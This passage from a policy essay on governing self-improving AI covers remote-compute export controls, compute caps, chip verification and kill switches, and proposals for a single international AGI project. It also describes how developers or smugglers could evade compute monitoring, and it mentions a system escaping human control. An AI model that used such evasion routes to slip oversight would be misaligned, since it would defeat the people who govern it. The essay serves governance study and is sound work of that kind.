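On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to this rented computing. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. The restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units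 of "total processing performance", the department's own measure, or about 750 H100 chips according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Several provisions extend the rule's reach.

- It covers chips already abroad. Data centres that were serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence if they want to continue.
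- Data centres that share computing work count as one.
- The rule looks past the direct customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it covers a customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company.
- If a data centre will not identify its customers, the department presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipments every month.

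The last provision favours large American cloud companies over local ones, which may never have done anything wrong.

The limit is low. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 750 of them would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. But the department counts capacity per data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites without reaching the limit. It could use those chips for small experiments, though not for one enormous training run.

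As with Lutnick's June letter about Anthropic's models, it is unclear whether the department had the power to make the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported the House's bill on remote access, which hasn't become law. China's foreign ministry called the new rule "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to respond.

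Smugglers may partly evade the rule, as they have with earlier controls. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Mint reports that the new controls could start a rush to smuggle chips out of Malaysian data centres.

Even perfect enforcement would only change who has the compute. Chips that Chinese customers do not get can go to American developers, who need no licence to train a successor at home. The rule may therefore widen the American lead without slowing self-improvement overall.

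### How thresholds wear away

A law can instead attach duties to the amount of compute that goes into one model, as the EU does at 10^25 FLOP and California and New York do at 10^26. Legislators like training compute because a developer can calculate it before a run starts, when there is no model to test yet. The developer multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. For instance, 100,000 H100s running for a month perform about 10^26 operations.

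Suppose a legislature capped runs at the higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP. As algorithms improve, developers can do more with the same number of operations. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap after t years achieves what would have taken 10^26 × g^t FLOP at the start.

| Years after the cap | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 6× a year | Accelerating case of the growth model |
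|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^29 |

In the accelerating case, a developer that had always stayed within the cap could, after three years, train a model that would originally have needed 1,800 times as much compute. Automated AI research, which the cap does not regulate, would have made the cap almost meaningless.

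The legislature could lower the cap to keep up. To allow the same capability after two years, it would have to cut the cap to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if growth is threefold a year, or to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP if it is sixfold. But it would need to know the growth rate, which is hard to estimate because developers keep their best methods secret.

A lower cap also applies to more people. Computation per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, so if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls by about three-quarters a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million in two years. A regulator that began by watching a handful of companies would soon have to watch hundreds of companies and universities.

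### Why a limit per run misses most of the research

At the end of 2025, half of Anthropic's compute could have performed about 1.9 × 10^27 operations in three months, so the run in the test case would be about nineteen times a cap of 10^26 FLOP. If the cap blocked that run, the developer could use the same chips for 1,900 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each, a hundredth of the cap. It could also run more AI researchers. Judging by cost, the same compute would be enough to repeat Anthropic's April experiment almost 500,000 times.

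OpenAI already used most of its R&D compute for experiments in 2024, and Epoch AI finds the same pattern at other developers. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's compute total, so a company can't lower the total by training the model in stages. But the total excludes the experiments the company ran to learn how to train the model.

A limit on all of a developer's research compute would fit better, because it covers experiments, AI researchers and final runs. If a developer could use only 30% of its chips for research, a request to use half of them would be rejected immediately, even if evaluators disagreed about whether the successor was safe. Because the rule wouldn't depend on a safety judgment, it would block safe projects as readily as dangerous ones.

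The difficulty is deciding what counts as research. The same model can write code for a customer and for its own successor on the same chips. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, so it could gain a lot of research capacity by relabelling a small part of the compute that serves users. The November export rules already distinguish between uses by exempting data centres that provide computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. But the main requirement for using the exemption is filing a report with the department.

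Even a developer that honestly complied with a compute cap could keep accelerating its AI development, because the growth model includes a case where progress accelerates without extra hardware. The cap would slow developers most if experiments are the bottleneck.

A limit on cluster size, the number of chips that work together, is easier to check because the building, power supply and network cables are visible. Under a limit of 10,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than nine months. However, the developer could build a hundred such clusters and use them to run experiments and AI researchers, neither of which needs many chips in one place. It might also learn to train one model across several clusters. A cluster limit therefore delays the successor's final training but does not affect most of the research that precedes it.

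A regulator could avoid the problem of definition by capping the total number of chips a developer has, whatever they are used for. Inspectors would then only need to count the chips. But the developer would have to choose between research and paying customers, and it might choose research.

### How outsiders could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, four of which matter most.

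| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and data centres | Who owns which chips, and where they are | Feasible within a year | Misses chips that nobody declares |
| Inspection on site | How many chips there are and whether they are on | Possible now, with the owner's consent | A chip's work leaves no physical trace |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Where large sites are and how busy they are | Satellites are reliable above about 10 megawatts | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
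| Mechanisms built into chips | Whether a chip follows agreed rules | Mostly designs | Owners may tamper with them; old chips lack them |

A registry of chips or data centres would be the quickest measure to set up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both kinds as highly feasible in under a year. It suggests registering every data centre that uses more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100 chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which is a step towards a registry.

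Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. But Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites. A government could learn more from sales records, permits and whistleblowers.

Finding hidden chips is the hardest task, and it gets harder as thresholds fall. A site just too small to spot reliably, at about 10 megawatts, holds about 10,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same amount of computation could match what had needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, enough to fill 66 such sites.

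Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about the other two tasks. So few factories make AI chips that governments could track every new chip, or stop production if tracking failed. Inspectors could also cut the power to a monitored site. This assessment is probably right about the engineering, but it leaves out consumer graphics chips and legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. It also relies on shutdown as a last resort, which would reliably stop prohibited research but would also stop permitted uses.

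Allowing some work and forbidding the rest is much harder. Nuclear inspectors can swab a surface for traces of enriched uranium, but inspectors in a data centre would find no physical difference between permitted and prohibited computations, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Power and network measurements can help, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together, whereas the load from serving customers rises and falls with demand. Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the work a company has declared and compare the results.

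These methods are better at recognising large training runs than automated AI research. An AI agent writing code for a customer uses a chip in much the same way as one writing code for its successor. To tell them apart, an inspector might have to read what the agents produce, including customers' private data and the company's most valuable secrets. A cap on research compute therefore depends on the least developed kind of verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a cautious rule in its draft agreement, which would require owners to power off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately check.

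Mechanisms built into chips could reduce the need for inspectors. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, adds a programmable device that checks each computation against agreed rules and blocks forbidden ones. It could prove that a chip had complied without revealing what the chip computed. The device would spread quickly through new chips if sales keep growing at their present rate, and inspectors might be able to fit it to old ones. But it must resist tampering by an owner who has physical access to the chip, plenty of money and perhaps a government's help. The rules must also be ones that a device can apply, and a device has no obvious way to recognise research on a successor system.

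### Who holds the switch

The most serious objection to these mechanisms is that they give whoever runs them a means of control. The draft agreement just described would give its Executive Council the ability to disable chips remotely when it could not verify compliance. The council could use that ability to stop a dangerous project, but also to disable chips in a political opponent's hospital or an ally's army. Anyone who stole the council's keys could do the same.

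In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, including remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. The suspicion was understandable, because American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, and much of the American interest in mechanisms built into chips comes from people who want stronger export controls.

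The danger depends on the method. A registry gives its keeper information, and an inspector can report a violation but needs someone else to act on it. A chip that stops when it loses permission lets the keyholder shut it down directly. Lutnick needed Anthropic's cooperation when he restricted Mythos 5 in June. With a switch in the chips, he could have acted alone, even against a company prepared to challenge him in court.

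Designers can divide this power by giving keys to several governments, but the default then determines what happens when the governments disagree. If chips run only while every keyholder renews permission, any one government can shut down all the developers. If stopping the chips instead requires every keyholder to agree, any one government can protect a developer that breaks the rules. In the test case, the evaluators are split and the keyholders probably would be too, so the first design would block the run and the second would let it go ahead.

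## Designs for a single controller

If several governments hold keys to the same chips, someone still has to prevail when they disagree. Some writers would settle this in advance by giving one body the final say. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gives the most general version of this idea. He defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

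A singleton could end an arms race by stopping anyone from racing. But if it went bad, no outside country could overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example.

A single controller has much less power than a singleton, because its authority covers only the six decisions. Even so, three arrangements that sound similar do not qualify as single controllers.

- A monopoly company has no competitors, but the state where it operates can overrule it.
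- A national project answers to one government, which has no authority over AI projects in other countries.
- An international project belongs to several governments, but companies and other countries can still run rival projects.

Each of these designs creates a single controller only if someone also stops everyone else from building self-improving AI. A single controller might in turn grow into a singleton. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers this possibility. If self-improvement is fast enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, could become a de facto world government.

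### A state project on the Manhattan model

The US Army built the atomic bomb in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would start a similar programme for AI by 2027 or 2028.

He expects a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the government, probably through defence contracts, rather than outright government ownership. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would contribute chips, talent and industry. A government chain of command would have the final say on all six decisions. Congress would provide the money, and he suggests that the Senate would confirm the key officials. The intelligence agencies would help keep the model weights at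 secure sites.

Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, the US would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects. Once the danger had passed, companies would go back to developing civilian uses privately. Aschenbrenner gives no date for this and no procedure for deciding that the danger is over.

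In his scenario, which is almost the same as the test case, safety measurements are ambiguous, the project could delay its next training run by three months, and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He would leave the choice to the chain of command, although he isn't confident that a government project would choose well. He therefore specifies who decides, but not what evidence they need or what happens if they can't agree.

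The idea has some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". On the left, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares Trump's Super Intelligence Force to the Manhattan Project, but so far the Force has coordinated policy and has not built anything.

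The original Manhattan Project began slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research. The full effort began in December 1941, nine months after the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. Democratic oversight was also weak. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of the project only after Roosevelt's death.

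The alliance with Britain didn't last either. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec in 1943 to pool their work on the bomb. In August 1946, a year after the US used it, Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain. Many members of Congress didn't know the Quebec Agreement existed. An AI coalition could break up in the same way once its strongest member no longer needed the others.

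The biggest difference is who has the technology at the start. The US government began the atomic project and ran it throughout, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* observes, but private companies built today's AI. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), adds that AI's leading figures are business people with enormous conflicts of interest. A president who wanted a similar project for AI would have to take over companies with shareholders around the world, and Anthropic alone was briefly worth more than $2 trillion.

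The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* questions whether the government needs to take over. If AI is a general input to thousands of products, the state can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry, as it does with most military technology. This is a good argument about finished products, but it is weaker for self-improvement, because a commercial model that can do AI research could help build a more dangerous successor.

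### CERN and the multinational consortium

In a "CERN for AI", governments would jointly run a laboratory that develops advanced AI. The model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments founded in 1954. Its member states own it, pay according to national income and have one vote each on its Council. They can also agree to dissolve it.

CERN has never had a monopoly. The American laboratory Fermilab ran a competing collider until 2011, and CERN took the lead by building a bigger one. Bostrom doubts that governments could feasibly build an AI project large enough to take the lead in the same way. CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results, but publishing dangerous model weights would be reckless. Bostrom expects that even with secrecy rules, theft would be hard to prevent with a staff drawn from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic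 protection.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose giving one institution a monopoly on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Member states would own MAGIC under a treaty and ban such runs outside it. Any country could join, and ideally both the United States and China would be among the first backers. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, and governments would check each other's compliance. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, also makes MAGIC responsible for preventing illegal development elsewhere.

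MAGIC would keep its weights on machines cut off from the internet, at a site in a neutral country such as Singapore. Researchers would work in separate groups and undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring. All members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, but few would have access to the most advanced research. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them.

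MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, make them provably safe, and only then expand their abilities. If researchers couldn't prove that a model was safe, they would stop building until they had new evidence. The run in the test case would therefore have to wait, because evaluators who disagree haven't proved that the model is safe.

But Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify who would judge the proof. They give no voting rule, no division of the six decisions among officials and no procedure for dissolving the organisation. They also set aside whether governments would agree to the plan. Every frontier developer would have to stop, and inspectors would have to look for sites far too small to see from space, because about 75 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach the threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a year. They would also lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

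### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed design comes from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The design is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Nine democracies would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are home to essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later, and large companies could buy shares.

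| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later investors, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half split equally and half by population | Unclear for non-members |

Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's main proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty leaves this out. Without this requirement, the United States could make major decisions alone if companies bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, because it would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, just over two-thirds.

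| Decision | Who would make it |
|---|---|
| Compute between actors | The treaty, which restricts outside training and gives members access to the best chips |
| Compute within the project | The contractor, overseen by an ordinary majority |
| Research direction and the successor's goals | Two-thirds for limits on the model's goals; an ordinary majority for the rest |
| Starting and stopping runs | An ordinary majority, within a safety policy approved by two-thirds |
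| Internal use and release | Two-thirds for deployment and for releasing weights |
| Changing the rules | Two-thirds |

The project would contract the work to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In the test case, the contractor would submit the request. Starting a run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could approve it alone unless the safety policy required the evaluators to agree. The allies would have more influence over the successor's goals and deployment, though the draft treaty doesn't specify whether internal use counts as deployment.

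Forethought's proposal deliberately limits the allies' influence. Forethought argues that giving them a veto over a few decisions would bring most of the benefits of an international project, while day-to-day American control would keep the project fast and acceptable to Washington.

The allies would also have physical safeguards in case the United States tried to seize the project after building AGI. Half the computing capacity would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought doesn't specify how many leaders would have to agree to use one.

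If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and split the key among the nine founders, so that decrypting them would require six of the nine. Cryptographers have known how to split a key this way since 1979. The method hides the key as one point on a curve and gives each founder a different point. With the right kind of curve, any six points determine the whole curve and therefore the key, but five points are consistent with every possible key.

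This would protect stored weights well. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and a project that automated its research would run its models continuously. Security would then depend on the data centres, half of them in the United States. A kill switch could stop those machines, but it couldn't delete a copy someone had already taken elsewhere.

Under Forethought's main proposal, members stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The draft treaty is slightly looser. It lets a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and can verify that the model can't meaningfully automate AI research. Half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 could have passed that threshold in under two months. A company that wanted to do the test-case run on its own would need permission, which it almost certainly couldn't get because the successor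 is meant to do research.

Countries that stayed outside the project but obeyed the training limit and didn't attack members would be "in good standing". They would get a share of the profits, restricted access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut all other non-members out of AI-related trade.

The project would try to get well ahead of any rival by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would make AGI arrive sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more freedom to slow down or pause. This trade is worthwhile only if the project uses that freedom. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

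### How Intelsat shared power

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US government chose to share a global satellite network with other countries. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They proposed a moon landing and a global satellite network. The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own network, but it would probably have served only rich countries.

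Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to work with other countries. The government negotiated with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and left out the United Nations, where it expected pressure for one vote per country. In August 1964 the negotiating countries signed interim agreements creating Intelsat, which launched its first satellite the following April and covered every continent by 1969.

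The agreements tied votes to expected telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members would reduce that share, but never below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the American votes plus 8.5% were enough for some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

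Europe accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, removed COMSAT as manager after a transition and made it easier to set up regional systems. The United States had held its majority for less than nine years.

The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it gained a lot by sharing one through Intelsat. Other countries built ground stations and agreed to reserve radio frequencies. The US government also got the type of satellite it preferred, which stayed above a fixed point on the Earth. This type served poor countries better than AT&T's design and suited the armed forces. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade, before regional systems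 and fibre-optic cables took much of its business. Its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of an important technology without being forced to. It is much weaker evidence about a technology with major military uses, because armed forces had their own satellites and so Intelsat never had to manage a weapon. Governments were also in a stronger position then, because only they could launch satellites, whereas private companies now own almost all AI chips.

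The promise to renegotiate is also less convincing for AGI. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could safely wait. A country with the first AGI might instead see its lead grow, and could refuse to give up its majority five years later. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to make the trade.

### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, in which people and governments around the world buy shares in companies that develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States. The model requires no new international organisation. A single controller is possible only in the version with one company. The version with several companies is close to the present situation and keeps control fragmented.

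Shareholders would own this company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp. Any one country's holding might be limited to 20%. Some shares could carry one vote and others ten or a thousand, with the most votes going to founders or to citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. The company would hold the weights and make the six decisions much as developers do now. The US government could forbid a product, or halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. It could also help AGI Corp buy its competitors, refuse licences to any that remained, and press other countries to ban competitors there.

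Final authority would still be split between the company and its host government. Bostrom considers this an advantage because each could restrain the other. To reassure foreign investors, the US government would promise not to nationalise the company, and a group of countries could hold keys to its data centres. For example, nine countries might each send a signed message at regular intervals, and the machines would run only as long as at least four messages arrived. Any six countries, but no fewer, could then stop the machines by withholding their messages.

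Bostrom argues that a project owned by stockholders would be fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans alone owned the project, in equal shares, the world's coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership, which is still extremely unequal. These figures are a better guide to who gets the profits than to who has control, since shares with a thousand votes each would let insiders keep a majority of the votes, as they did at SpaceX and Anthropic.

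In the test case, AGI Corp's executives and board would decide unless the government stepped in. Bostrom admits that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved rapidly. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force or officials stationed inside the company, but doesn't say who would decide if the company and the government disagreed about a run that no law prohibits. The model is the easiest of the four to adopt, mainly because it changes the least. He proposes it for the period before superintelligence and sets no end date.

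| Design | Owner | Who could approve the test-case run | Who holds the weights | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State project | Government and companies jointly | A government chain of command | The project, at secure sites | When the danger has passed |
| MAGIC | Member states | MAGIC, once the system is proven safe | MAGIC, offline | Not specified |
| Intelsat for AGI | Investors, with a US majority | The US, within an agreed safety policy | Nine founders, in encrypted parts | New agreement within five years of AGI, or in 2045 |
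| Open global investment, one company | Shareholders worldwide | The company, unless the host government forbids it | The company | No fixed date |

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments have discussed a single controller for a dangerous technology before. In March 1946 a US State Department committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, largely the work of a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel concluded that inspectors could not reliably tell peaceful nuclear work from military. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step, starting with uranium mining. If inspectors found anyone else running a uranium mine, that would be proof of a violation, whatever the mine's purpose. MAGIC's ban on large training runs works the same way.

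The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then negotiate over control, and the veto would remain. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. In December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never put the plan into effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

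The order of concessions was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to accept foreign inspectors and abandon its own programme while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviets also expected America's friends to outvote them in the new authority. Historians disagree on whether better terms would have helped, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan that stopped that work.

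Intelsat for AGI proposes a partly similar design. Other countries would give up frontier training at the start, while the United States would keep a majority of the votes and half the project's compute. Their protection would be a promise about sovereignty, and they would have no way of their own to shut the project down if it broke that promise.

### Would governments join in time?

Forethought describes several reasons for the United States to join. Allies would share the cost, and their researchers might be more willing to work for an international project than a purely American one. The project could also have first claim on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. If these reasons weren't enough, allies could threaten to withhold that equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a competing project. Forethought thinks these threats wouldn't have to be very credible, because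 the United States would keep most of its control if it joined.

The threats look weak today. The chipmaker TSMC is based in Taiwan, which isn't among the founders. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's lithography machines, but they contain American components, which gives Washington some control over where they go. Forethought argues that governments would act differently if they believed an intelligence explosion was close, because they might otherwise lose all power. However, it thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a very important but ordinary technology. The main attraction would then be sharing the cost, which may not persuade a government whose companies can raise $80 billion on the stock market.

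China is a harder case. Forethought assumes that the United States would reject China as a founder, so it invites China to join later and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. If China stayed outside but stopped frontier training, it would get about 0.9% of the equity, from the portion reserved for countries in good standing, based on its roughly 17% of the world's population. It could buy more by joining, but all the later investors together would have only 23%, which is a poor offer for a country with its own chip designers and frontier developers.

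Bostrom is more modest about what his model could achieve. He thinks owning shares in an American company might make rivals slightly less eager to race, but not enough to make them give up their own projects now. He thinks they might change their minds if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing would probably end in catastrophe, or if one company's lead made competition pointless. He also doubts that the United States and China would now close their projects in favour of a joint one.

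Even willing governments might be too slow. Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, proposes a United Nations body that would enforce a moratorium and run a joint research programme, and allows five to seven years to build it. In the accelerating case of the growth model, software efficiency would run away in less than four years. Intelsat's interim agreements took only two years to negotiate after Congress acted, but software in the accelerating case would become 38 times more efficient in two years.

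Supporters have a few ways to save time. Forethought recommends starting with a small group and a temporary treaty, as Intelsat did. Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, and build MAGIC on those. Bostrom's design uses companies that already exist. Aschenbrenner expects fear to speed things up, as it did in March 2020, when Covid led Congress to approve trillions of dollars within weeks.

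A frightened government might well act quickly, but it would probably use whatever plan was ready, which is partly why Forethought published its draft treaty. In a companion note, Forethought proposes that the United States pause frontier development for one month once AI crosses agreed thresholds, and use the time to draft treaties with other countries. A month is very short for that. Intelsat's founders took two years to agree on telephone satellites, and they postponed the hardest questions.

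## One project or several: the arguments tested

Even if governments could create a single project in time, it might not be worth having. Most of the debate is about a smaller step than giving one project control worldwide. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if the United States merged all Western AGI projects, or closed all but the leader, while China kept its own. Some arguments for a single project work only if China stops too.

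### The case for one project

The case rests on four premises.

1. Rivals cut safety to stay ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Competition can also improve safety, because developers want to look more responsible than their rivals and customers prefer systems they can trust. But customers can reward only what they can see. They will notice if a chatbot deletes their files, but not if a developer takes a shortcut in training a successor that never leaves the company.

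2. Fewer projects mean less rivalry. Teams inside one project would still compete for chips, and China might speed up in response to an American merger. Supporters can answer that no team could start a run without its director's permission, and that pooled compute would lengthen the American lead, which the project could then spend on going slowly. This assumes that politicians who paid for a project to beat China would let it slow down.

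3. One project is easier to secure. It has fewer systems to defend and can call on the intelligence agencies. It is also a more valuable target, and the government could help several companies with their security instead. However, a thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance against a single project, but only 33% against each of three because it must divide its effort. If the attempts are independent, it steals at least one model about 70% of the time (1 − 0.67³).

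4. One decision-maker can stop. When several developers agree to pause, the pause lasts only as long as all of them keep to it. A regulator with authority over every developer could also stop them, without merging anything. It would have to find out what each company was doing, though, whereas the head of a single project could look at the project's own machines. The drawback is that the head of a single project can also refuse to stop.

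### The case for several

The opposing case also has four premises.

1. Competition limits each actor's power. Customers can leave a developer that abuses its position, and rivals have the expertise to expose it. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* accepts that several projects could spread power, but points out that a few of them might collude, and that three would still be very few. Collusion is at least harder than obedience, because each company can gain by breaking ranks.

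2. Independent teams catch errors. Developers read the same papers, hire from one another and use similar tests, so they may all miss the same flaw. A partly independent check is still useful, and a director can't overrule a team at another company.

3. Wider access spreads benefits. Competing companies have a reason to sell better products sooner and for less. A single project could get a similar result by letting many companies sell services based on its model. Hadshar and Davidson reply that such access would depend on policy, which the project could reverse, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell to survive.

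4. No single mistake is final. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that one organisation could permanently build in values that much of the world rejects, or stagnate as large institutions often do. Other projects could correct both mistakes. They could not necessarily correct a catastrophe, since a system that escapes human control at one company endangers everyone. This premise is therefore strong for bad values and bad management, and weak for the accidents that worry supporters of a single project most.

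### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the danger from rivalry. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

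Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is below 1, a team with no skill and no precautions beats any completely careful team. If μ is 10, dropping all precautions rarely changes who wins.

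Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε/n, because it matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The expected gain equals the added risk when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Each extra team raises the risk, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose by being careless.

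If every team knows every team's capability, the leader has to consider what the runner-up will do. A runner-up that trails by Δ can win only by being less safe than the leader by at least Δ, which is worthwhile unless the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, any safety level above 0.3 would give the runner-up a reason to undercut the leader, and a level of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

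For e = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

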